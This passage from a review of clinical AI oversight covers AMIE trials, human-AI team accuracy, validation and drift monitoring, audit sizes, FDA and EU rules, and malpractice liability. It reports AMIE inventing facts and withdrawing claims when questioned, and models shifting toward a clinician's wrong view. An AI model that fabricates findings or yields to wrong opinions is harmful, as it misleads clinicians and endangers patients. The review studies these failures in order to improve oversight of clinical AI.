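3. A physician reads these beside the full conversation and edits them. The physician then either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

The physician can do this at any time after the interview. Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 scenarios played by actors. A group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants also conducted the interviews and wrote the notes under the same rules. Experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had prepared them.

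| | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without personal medical advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| First diagnosis right, as scored by an AI model | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Cases in which edits did not improve the diagnoses | 93% | 80% | 83% |

The last row matters most for oversight. In AMIE's 60 cases, the reviewing physicians' edits improved the list of diagnoses in four and made it worse in 13. The physicians consistently corrected facts that AMIE had invented, so their review was much better at catching false statements than at improving the diagnosis. The harmful edits fit the earlier finding that experts sometimes overrule right answers. They may also partly reflect disagreement among doctors, since other physicians rated the edits and may have had different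 ideas of a good note.

Reviewing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The physicians still found the work demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long. They also could not question the patient directly, as they might in practice. The comparison is unfair to the human interviewers, who had not been trained to consult by text without giving their opinion.

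*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* describes AMIE's first use with real patients, at a clinic in Boston. One hundred adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did suggest possible diagnoses to patients, but a physician watched each conversation live and could stop it if the patient was at risk. No physician needed to. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because even if 3% of conversations were dangerous enough to stop, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 (0.97^100). Having a physician watch every chat would also take much of the time that AMIE is meant to save.

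AMIE included the final diagnosis in its list of up to seven for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointments, and ranked it first for 55. These figures may be too high because the clinic's doctors had access to AMIE's list, and no test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the patients. The researchers who determined the final diagnoses did not see AMIE's output, but they did read the patients' charts, so if a doctor had adopted AMIE's suggestion and written it there, it would count as correct.

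Clinicians also did not always do the planned review. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported having had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. The clinic received the transcripts and summaries by email rather than through its record system, so better software might solve much of this problem.

### Cardiologists working with AMIE

Physicians can also use AMIE as an adviser while they work. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, tested this with the past records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one working alone and the other able to read AMIE's assessment and ask AMIE questions. Heart specialists then compared the two assessments without knowing which had been made with AMIE's help.

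| Specialists' judgement | Cardiologist with AMIE | Cardiologist alone |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred assessment (20.6% were ties) | 46.7% | 32.7% |
| Clinically significant error | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Important content missing | 17.8% | 37.4% |

The general cardiologists reported a clinically significant hallucination by AMIE in seven of the 107 cases (6.5%). The true rate could be higher, because this counts only the hallucinations they noticed, and the specialists did not review AMIE's answers separately. Some of the significant errors that remained in 13.1% of assisted assessments may be hallucinations that the general cardiologists accepted.

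When cardiologists questioned a hallucination, AMIE often corrected itself. In one case, it described abnormal muscle in the heart's main pumping chamber, which the scan report did not mention, and withdrew the claim when asked about it. This is useful but weak evidence that AMIE can identify its mistakes. A model that withdraws any claim a doctor questions would also withdraw false ones, and the experiments by Lopez and colleagues show that many models move towards a clinician's view when that view is wrong. A better test would also challenge AMIE's correct statements and measure how often it maintains them.

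The specialists came from the same centre as the patients, and only one of them judged each pair of assessments. AMIE used written reports instead of the scans, and nobody examined or spoke to a patient. The trial shows that AMIE's help improved written assessments, but not that patients would live longer or have fewer unnecessary tests.

Evidence from ordinary care is still limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which patients used a different chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. They interpret this as evidence against uncritical copying, but the result would have been the same if physicians had ignored the chatbot. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*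 reports that a nationwide randomised study of AMIE with the telehealth company Included Health is under way.

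## Checking the system when single outputs cannot be checked

Having a clinician approve every output is the most familiar safeguard against AI errors, but the physicians who reviewed AMIE's cases made its list of diagnoses worse more often than they improved it. Where review adds so little, a hospital can test the whole AI system before using it and then keep measuring its errors, much as laboratories do with their analysers.

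### When the AI alone scores higher than the team

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial took place in late 2023 and used six written cases. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and sensible next tests. In the statistical analysis, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

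The comparison favoured the model in two ways. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, while the physicians received no training in writing prompts. Clinicians had also selected and summarised the facts of each case, so GPT-4 did not have to get them from a patient. Goh and colleagues warn against taking their result as support for using LLMs to diagnose patients without physician oversight.

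Training helps physicians but does not bring them up to the model's level. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained physicians with an LLM scored 27.5 points higher than those with conventional resources, but the LLM alone scored another 11.5 points higher. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial with 70 clinicians in which the AI compared its assessment with the clinician's and commented on their disagreements. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave it second, compared with 75% with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the teams' scores.

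Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI in many fields. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which puts the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted ones. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. This probably exaggerates the shortfall a little, because when the person and the AI perform similarly, chance helps to decide which one counts as better.

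The same researchers had found a similar pattern in 2024 in 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when the person was better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

Clinical studies suggest the same but are less conclusive. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* describes a review of 52 such studies, in which AI helped clinicians, particularly junior ones, but the team rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Clinicians gained more when they saw the AI's output together with the case than when they judged the case first. One would expect this if the AI was usually right and clinicians who had already decided were slower to accept its answer. For LLMs, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang,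 Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only two eligible studies of diagnostic accuracy. Their combined results were compatible with anything from a large loss in accuracy to a very large gain.

Some people conclude that physicians should leave some tasks entirely to AI. Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* is the opening of an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* by Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors. They argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, physicians who correct its errors are likely to make care worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some areas by 2030. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that one co-author runs an AI healthcare company and another invests in it and in OpenAI. It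 adds that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, which they acknowledge.

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that physicians have to stay in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them. He was appealing to preference more than answering the data. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji makes the stronger objection that better performance on a measurable task does not guarantee better care. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an LLM improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed just as often. The evidence for human-AI teams has the same gap. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that most of 140 studies reported benefits, but researchers usually measured short-term tasks and not what happened to patients.

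### When people still add something

A reviewer improves on the AI's accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce, which gets harder as the AI improves. Suppose the reviewer overrules 4% of correct outputs, about the rate in the study of ear images. If the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer introduces 36 errors and has to correct more than 36 of the AI's 100. If the AI is right in 980 cases, the reviewer introduces about 39 errors and has only 20 to correct, so accuracy would fall even if they corrected all 20. Review could still be worthwhile if the AI's 20 errors were deadly and the reviewer's 39 were harmless.

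Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) develop this idea mathematically in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* and apply it to seven clinical case studies. They conclude that a clinician and an AI together can outperform either alone, even when clinicians are prone to automation bias, provided the two tend to make different mistakes. They also describe a "dominance trap", in which clinicians who work with a much stronger AI stop correcting it, so errors they could have caught get through.

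Clinicians and LLMs seem to make different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* combined diagnoses from physicians and LLMs on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than individual physicians, single LLMs, and groups of only physicians or only LLMs. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* explains that when the AI failed, a human professional could often make up for it. Pooling several opinions is different from asking one doctor to approve a finished answer, and a hospital can rarely afford several physicians per case.

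People also contribute when they have information the AI lacks, such as from examining the patient. Dividing the work between people and AI may help too. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where each handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

### Testing the system before use

When clinicians can correct few of the errors in individual outputs, the hospital has to know how many errors to expect. The first step is *local validation*, which means running the system on the hospital's own past patients and comparing its outputs with the reference standard. A good result at another hospital is not enough. For example, the same Epic sepsis score means different things in different hospitals.

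Local validation requires many patients. If the system detects 40 of 50 known cases, its sensitivity is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With 200 known cases, the margin is about 5.5 points. If a disease affects 2% of patients, a hospital needs about 2,500 records to find 50 cases and about 10,000 to find 200. A small hospital may have to pool its records with those of similar hospitals.

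Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, proposes that hospitals treat the evidence as a set of promises:

- *Reliability:* the system's stated probabilities match what happens to patients.
- *Scope and equity:* the developer states which patients the system is for, and it works about equally well in each relevant group of them.
- *Shift and uncertainty:* when a patient differs from those in the training data, the system reports more uncertainty or passes the case to a person.

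For each promise, Kelly proposes that the hospital and the developer agree in advance who provides the evidence, who verifies it, and what failure would lead the hospital to restrict or suspend the system. The proposal has not been tested, and Kelly acknowledges that many of the measures have no accepted threshold. For those measures, a hospital could compare later results with those at launch.

The next step is to run the system silently, processing live data without showing clinicians the outputs, as the Duke team did with Sepsis Watch for three months. This exposes practical faults that may not appear in cleaned past records, such as a laboratory value that arrives in the wrong unit or an hour late. It also shows how many alerts staff would receive each day.

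A silent period also helps because treatment can hide whether a sepsis warning was right. Clinicians do not see the warnings during this period, so the warnings cannot change treatment and the hospital can compare them with what happened under usual care. The period should be long enough to include a useful number of sepsis cases. An independent clinician also has to review serious warnings promptly, because withholding an obviously correct one could harm a patient.

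### A trial of a whole way of working

A randomised trial can test the AI together with the people who use it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report such a trial, with 105,934 Swedish women, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, according to Lund University, an AI system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

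| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sánchez adds that the AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. This is much better evidence than a test of the software alone, because it reflects the radiologists' over-reliance, their corrections and the second readings they no longer did. But a radiologist cannot use it to tell whether the score for a particular woman is right, and it does not separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the marks.

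The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The first two rows add up to about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without it. Researchers assigned the women at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Apart from chance, the additional cancers must be ones that would otherwise have been found later or never have caused harm, and sensitivity counts detecting either kind as a success. Cancers found between screenings, which matter more to patients, were only slightly less common with AI, and that difference could be due to chance. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of harmless cancers.

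### Watching the system in use

A result like the Swedish one applies to the version of the software that the researchers tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. Both versions gave their highest score to about 45% of cancers that appeared between screenings. The update looks like an improvement, but a clinic that installs it also changes which women's mammograms are read by two radiologists, because in the Swedish trial a second radiologist read those with the highest score.

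The hospital can detect such changes with *known test cases*, the equivalent of a laboratory's control samples. Staff keep, say, 200 past cases with established answers and run them through the system every week and after every update. Many image models always give the same output for the same input, so any difference means somebody has changed the software, its settings or the way it receives images. An LLM may word its answer differently each time, so staff run each case several times and compare its rate of serious errors with the rate in earlier runs. The developer must not train on the test cases, or the system could do well on them and badly on new patients.

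A fixed set of test cases cannot show that the system has become less suitable as patients change. Hospitals therefore monitor for *drift*, a gradual change in the patients, the data or the relationship between them. Some signs of drift are available immediately, such as changes in the patients' average age, the share of missing values, and the share of cases that the system flags or declines.

Suppose an ECG model normally flags 6% of 1,000 tracings a week, or 60. The weekly count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.06 × 0.94) = 7.5. If the hospital investigates whenever the count is more than three standard deviations from 60 (below 38 or above 82), chance alone will cause a false alarm about once in seven years. With limits of two standard deviations, chance would cause two or three false alarms a year.

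A jump from 60 flags a week to 95 could come from a faulty electrode, a new clinic with sicker patients, or a real rise in heart disease, so somebody has to find out why. It is more dangerous if the model keeps flagging 60 people a week but they are the wrong people, because the count doesn't change. Hospitals can find such errors only by comparing outputs with the right answers.

### How large an audit has to be

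When later events do not show whether outputs were correct, experts can audit a sample of them. The sample has to be random, because one drawn from staff complaints would miss most of the errors nobody noticed. The auditors should also judge each case before they see the output, or they may accept its mistakes.

Suppose that 2% of an LLM's comments on laboratory results contained a serious error at launch, and the hospital wants to notice if the rate reaches 4%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, which corresponds to 1.645 in the formula below, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise, which corresponds to 0.842. The approximate number of comments is:

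n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 391

An exact calculation gives a slightly larger audit of 425 comments, with an alarm at 14 or more errors. If the error rate is still 2%, auditors will find 8.5 errors on average, and 14 or more about 5% of the time. If it has risen to 4%, they will find 17 on average, and 14 or more about 80% of the time.

At five minutes per comment, this takes about 35 hours. If the LLM writes 1,000 comments a month and experts audit 100 of them, the audit will take more than four months. By then, the higher error rate will have added about 85 serious errors. Larger rises can be detected with far fewer comments. About 55 are enough to detect a rise from 2% to 10%, if four errors trigger the alarm.

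The calculation assumes the hospital knows the original rate exactly. If it has only an estimate from an earlier audit, it needs about 900 comments in each audit. The calculation also assumes auditors find every error. If they miss half, the rates they see are 1% and 2%, and they need about 800 comments instead of 425. Clinicians often miss errors in text, so having two auditors check each comment may be a better use of time than checking twice as many comments.

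### Facts to print beside the output

Clinicians rarely have time to read a validation report, but a few facts from it could help them decide how far to rely on an output. For a positive result from an ECG model, the screen might show:

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| What this result has meant here | "Of the last 200 patients with this result, 50 had a low ejection fraction" |
| Who the system is not for | "Not tested on patients with pacemakers" |
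| Whether this patient is unusual | "Only 12 patients in the local test were over 90" |
| The condition of the system | "Version 2.1; passed its last audit in October 2026" |

The first fact is the most useful because it applies to this result and this hospital, and because it is a count, which physicians reason with better than percentages. A general figure such as "94% accurate" is less useful because it does not distinguish between positive and negative results. The clinician can use the second and third facts to see when the first may not apply. They help the clinician to use the output, as a reference interval does for a potassium result, but they do not show whether the output is right. Kelly recommends a longer document, called a model card, that gives results for each group of patients. A model card suits the people who buy and supervise the system better than a doctor on a ward.

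### Is proven accuracy enough?

Even if a system passes all these tests, clinicians might want reasons before acting on its output. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes two views. On the Validation View, thorough testing is enough, while on the Explanation View, clinicians also need to understand why the system gave this output.

The philosopher Alex John London defends testing by pointing out, like Sendak and colleagues, that doctors often use what works before they know why. London adds that convincing explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible because they thought this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to explain accepts more missed diagnoses so that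 its doctors can feel they understand the model.

Critics respond by citing a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could go home, some of them might have died. London replies that the model correctly predicted who would die under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different, untested decision. That is right, but people do not always notice that they have tested the wrong question. Inspecting the model can reveal this before patients are harmed, which is a good reason for developers to explain models to the people who test them, but a weaker reason to show every clinician an explanation of every output.

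Holm's main argument concerns decisions that doctors share with patients. Suppose an AI system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate, but not why this operation is better for her than the alternatives, so she lacks the information she needs to make her own choice. Holm accepts that accuracy may be enough for some other decisions.

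Defenders of validation can reply that she needs to know how women like her have fared after each operation. Trials provide that information, but a list of the model's most influential inputs does not, and the list may misrepresent how the model reached its output. Holm answers that a simplified explanation can still be a real one. The ideal gas law helps people understand gases although no gas follows it exactly. But scientists know how far, and under what conditions, they can rely on that law, and the explanations clinicians receive have seldom been tested this way.

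Separating findings from recommendations resolves part of the disagreement. Echocardiograms can show how often an AI system is right about a low ejection fraction, so proven accuracy seems enough for that output. A recommendation to remove both breasts has no comparable reference standard until somebody decides how much additional life would justify the loss. A system that ranks treatments already includes such a judgement, and the patient should be able to replace it with her own. She needs reasons based on outcomes and values, not an account of the network's calculations. Blackman and Veerapen also take a middle position, finding a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

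### Whether clinicians lose their skills

Experts need to be able to judge cases without the AI, both for audits and when a hospital's software fails. Regular use of AI might erode that ability. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy. Sánchez reports that endoscopists working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards, so they found adenomas they could remove in six fewer patients per hundred.

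Emanuel and his co-authors cite loss of skill as one reason AI's lead over physicians will grow. Sánchez more cautiously treats the result as a reason to investigate, because it comes from a single before-and-after comparison. Without a similar group of endoscopists who never used AI, nobody can tell how much of the fall would have happened anyway. The doctors may have become busier, or the patients may have changed. If doctors tended to use the AI for patients at higher risk, those examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall is still large enough to take seriously, and people plausibly search less carefully once they are used to software that searches for them.

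A better study would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months and then have all of them work without it. Researchers would also have to follow them for longer to see whether any lost skill returns. But in any colonoscopy without AI, the endoscopist may miss an adenoma that the software would have helped find, since it raised detection in the randomised trials. Hospitals that want to monitor their doctors' skills could avoid this risk by testing them on recorded examinations in which the position of every polyp is known.

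## What law and liability require of the clinician

The clinician who acts on an AI system's output remains responsible for the decision, however well the hospital has tested the system. Under US law, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees a piece of software depends on whether the clinician can review its recommendations.

### The American test

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software does not count as a medical device, which frees its developer from the FDA's rules for devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions such software has to meet:

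1. It does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as an ECG waveform.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

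Only the fourth condition is about checking. The first depends on the type of input. Software that turns an analyser's signal into a potassium result is a device, while software that reads the finished result from the patient's record may not be. Software that draws a box around a polyp is a device because it analyses images, even though an endoscopist can easily check the box.

Developers can sell software that fails the test, but they must satisfy the FDA. In effect, the Act lets clinicians' review replace the FDA's.

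To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers give clinicians:

- the software's purpose, and the users and patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be;
- a plain description of how the developer built and tested it, with enough about the data and results for clinicians to judge whether it suits their patients;
- the relevant facts about the current patient, including any missing or unexpected values.

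These recommendations are not binding, and developers may meet the condition in other ways, but complex or proprietary software is not exempt. In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA treats it as a device because its developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the key variables behind each recommendation, or whether the test cases were independent of the training cases.

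Most of the recommended information is about the system, and a clinician could have all of it and still be unable to check a particular output. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules for software that meets the other conditions and predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to regulate a version that predicts events in the next 24 hours. The clinician has more time to study a long-term prediction, but still cannot check it for an individual patient.

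### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, exempted much less software than a 2019 draft had, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* lists support for time-critical decisions among the reasons software failed the third condition. The FDA also warned that a single answer could cause automation bias where a list of options might not, according to NAMSA's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Final Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software*.

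The FDA's 2026 revision, issued on 6 January, deals with urgency mainly under the fourth condition, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA corrected the revision on 29 January to remove leftover references to urgency from the third condition. Moving urgency to the fourth condition makes little practical difference, because software for urgent decisions still fails the test.

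The more important change is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce its device rules when software gives only one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Still, Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) finds that the FDA kept many of its existing policies and did not fundamentally deregulate.

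The leniency lets software that wrongly rules out the alternatives show one answer when the clinician most needs to see others. But the evidence for preferring lists is poor. Radiologists accepted GPT-4's wrong diagnoses far more often when it gave a list than when it gave a short answer.

### A drug suggestion, a sepsis alert and an ECG

The table applies the test to three outputs, using the FDA's own examples where possible.

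| | Cholesterol drugs suggested from a guideline | Sepsis alert | ECG read by AI for a weak heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions 1 and 2: type of input | Passes, because it uses test results and patient details from the record | Passes with single results, but may fail with hourly vital signs, which can count as a pattern | Fails, because a waveform is a pattern |
| Condition 3: recommendation | Passes if it lists suitable drugs | Fails, because it reports a specific condition | Fails, even if it only recommends a follow-up test |
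| Condition 4: review | Passes if it shows the guideline and how the patient matches it | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Makes no difference, since it is already a device |
| Result | Not a device | Device | Device |

The drug suggestion fits the fourth condition well because a doctor can read the guideline, compare its criteria with the patient's results and see whether the software applied it correctly. But this check cannot show whether another drug would have worked better for this patient.

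If AI software detects a weak heart from an ECG, an echocardiogram can show whether it was right, but neither a second test nor an explanation would exempt the software from FDA regulation. That seems sensible, because the clinician cannot see the finding in the tracing and the FDA can require evidence from many patients.

### Information, oversight and explanation in Europe

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which will include many medical ones. Under Article 13, developers must give users instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it, including by interpreting its output, overriding it and staying aware of automation bias. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's part in those decisions.

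Most of these duties do not yet apply to medical AI. According to the law firm COBALT, the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to The National Law Review, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that postponed them, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national bodies. It also allows the European Commission to limit some of the AI Act's requirements where product law already protects people equally well. The amendment weakens an existing duty on AI training, so that organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure it.

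*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) criticises the Act for not specifying what a meaningful explanation is in a clinic. In one example, an AI system gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being cancer and shows the radiologist a heat map. When the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, the radiologist has no answer.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may not help either. It gives people a right to information about the logic of solely automated decisions. Ankolekar points out that a clinician usually makes the final decision, so the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their claim to an explanation.

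The AI Act's right to an explanation may also be narrower than Ankolekar suggests. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 86 covers only systems listed in one annex, such as those that triage emergency patients. Software that is high-risk because it is a medical device comes under a different annex.

Ankolekar suggests that a useful explanation would cover what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its main limitations, and the alternatives. Hospitals could test whether patients can answer questions on these points after an appointment. This is a better standard than requiring a heat map. For the nodule, if the hospital has checked the figure, the radiologist might say that about 87 of every 100 nodules with this score turned out to be cancer.

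### Liability for following AI and for rejecting it

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused harm. Courts ask what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. A clinician can therefore face liability for following wrong AI advice or for rejecting correct advice.

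In a November Axios article, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that there are few legal precedents and that researchers have turned to mock juries. In the main study, published in 2025, Michael Bernstein's group at Brown University presented more than 1,300 lay people with two invented lawsuits, one about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and the other about a radiologist who missed lung cancer in a patient who died. According to *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025), the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, which differed in whether AI was involved, what it had found, and whether participants learned its error rate. The table shows four of these versions for the brain bleed case.

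| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and its negative results are wrong at a stated rate | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had rejected the AI's correct finding of cancer. That was the worst position for the radiologist, but agreeing with a wrong finding gave only modest protection. Half of the participants still blamed the radiologist when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed.

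Participants knew that the AI had been right about this patient, but the radiologist could not have known that. If 80 of every 100 flags are false alarms, a radiologist who rejects a flag is usually right. Bettelheim reports that fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. A hospital's records of how often its AI is wrong may therefore help defend its clinicians as well as guide them.

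In a second study, 282 people judged a radiologist who missed the same bleed after the AI had flagged it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI. This fell to 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after the AI. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error for the difference would be about 11 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

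A second reading may therefore protect radiologists in court more than it protects patients, because experiments have not shown that deciding before seeing the AI's answer improves accuracy much. A second reading also takes time, and Bernstein worries that radiologists will instead order more scans to avoid blame. If only 20 of 100 flags are right, ordering a scan for every flag means 80 scans for patients without the suspected condition.

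### When the advice departs from standard care

Legal scholars had predicted that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI advice that departs from usual practice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this prediction on 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

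One study analyzed responses from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy harmed her. An AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Advice and decision | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
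|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

All three groups thought accepting standard advice was more reasonable than rejecting it. When the AI gave nonstandard advice, the doctor had to depart from either usual practice or the AI's advice, and participants judged the two choices about equally reasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI.

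That is fair for the American adults but less certain for the German physicians. The physicians' ratings are compatible with an advantage of up to 0.67 points for accepting nonstandard advice, almost as large as the difference in their ratings for standard advice. The study also used only one scenario, about one drug dose. In a real case, experts would examine whether the dose made medical sense, and American jurors would hear experts from both sides.

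Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, and require AI companies to carry insurance and disclose performance data. A shield that covered doctors who ignored obvious errors would go too far. The case for protection is stronger when the doctor had no way to detect the error.

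### Vetoes over autonomous prescribing

Some policymakers want AI to act without a clinician's approval. A bill in the US Congress, H.R. 238, would let AI qualify as a prescriber, and a pilot in Utah already lets an AI agent renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, argue that such systems risk leaving clinicians liable for decisions they cannot meaningfully verify. They propose three minimum requirements:

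- The system has calibrated confidence, and passes a case to a clinician when its confidence is too low.
- It tells the clinician whether it is unsure because several drugs are reasonable or because it has seen few similar patients.
- It keeps a record of the reasoning behind each decision, so that others can audit it and assign responsibility.

They accept that a system with these limits would be more like closely supervised decision support than an autonomous prescriber, and see this as the point of their argument.

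They also surveyed 136 American prescribers, mostly from one university hospital system. Support for prescribing without sign-off was highest for renewing low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, at 23.5%, and was about 5% or less for any new prescription. When several drugs were reasonable, 71% wanted to see the options with the AI's confidence in each. When the patient was unlike those in the training data, only 37% wanted this, and 47% preferred to see the clinical data without a recommendation.

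The survey supports the requirements less than LaRocco and colleagues suggest. Two-thirds of respondents said they would not permit AI to prescribe without a calibrated way of passing on uncertain cases, but this group probably included some people who opposed AI prescribing altogether, because the question offered no answer for them. Respondents also held clinicians more responsible for harm when the clinician had approved a low-confidence prescription than a high-confidence one, but the difference was only 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 5. That is weak evidence that stating the AI's confidence makes clinicians willing to accept liability.

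LaRocco and colleagues argue that an AI system with authority to prescribe needs some signal for each decision to determine when it should stop, though its estimates of uncertainty need not be perfect. They are answering two objections. The first is that they demand more than other fields do, since doctors use treatments that have worked in trials without fully understanding them, and regulators of self-driving cars rely on restricted use and investigations after accidents. The second is that estimates of uncertainty may be unreliable for real patients, so it might be safer to limit the AI to a few simple tasks.

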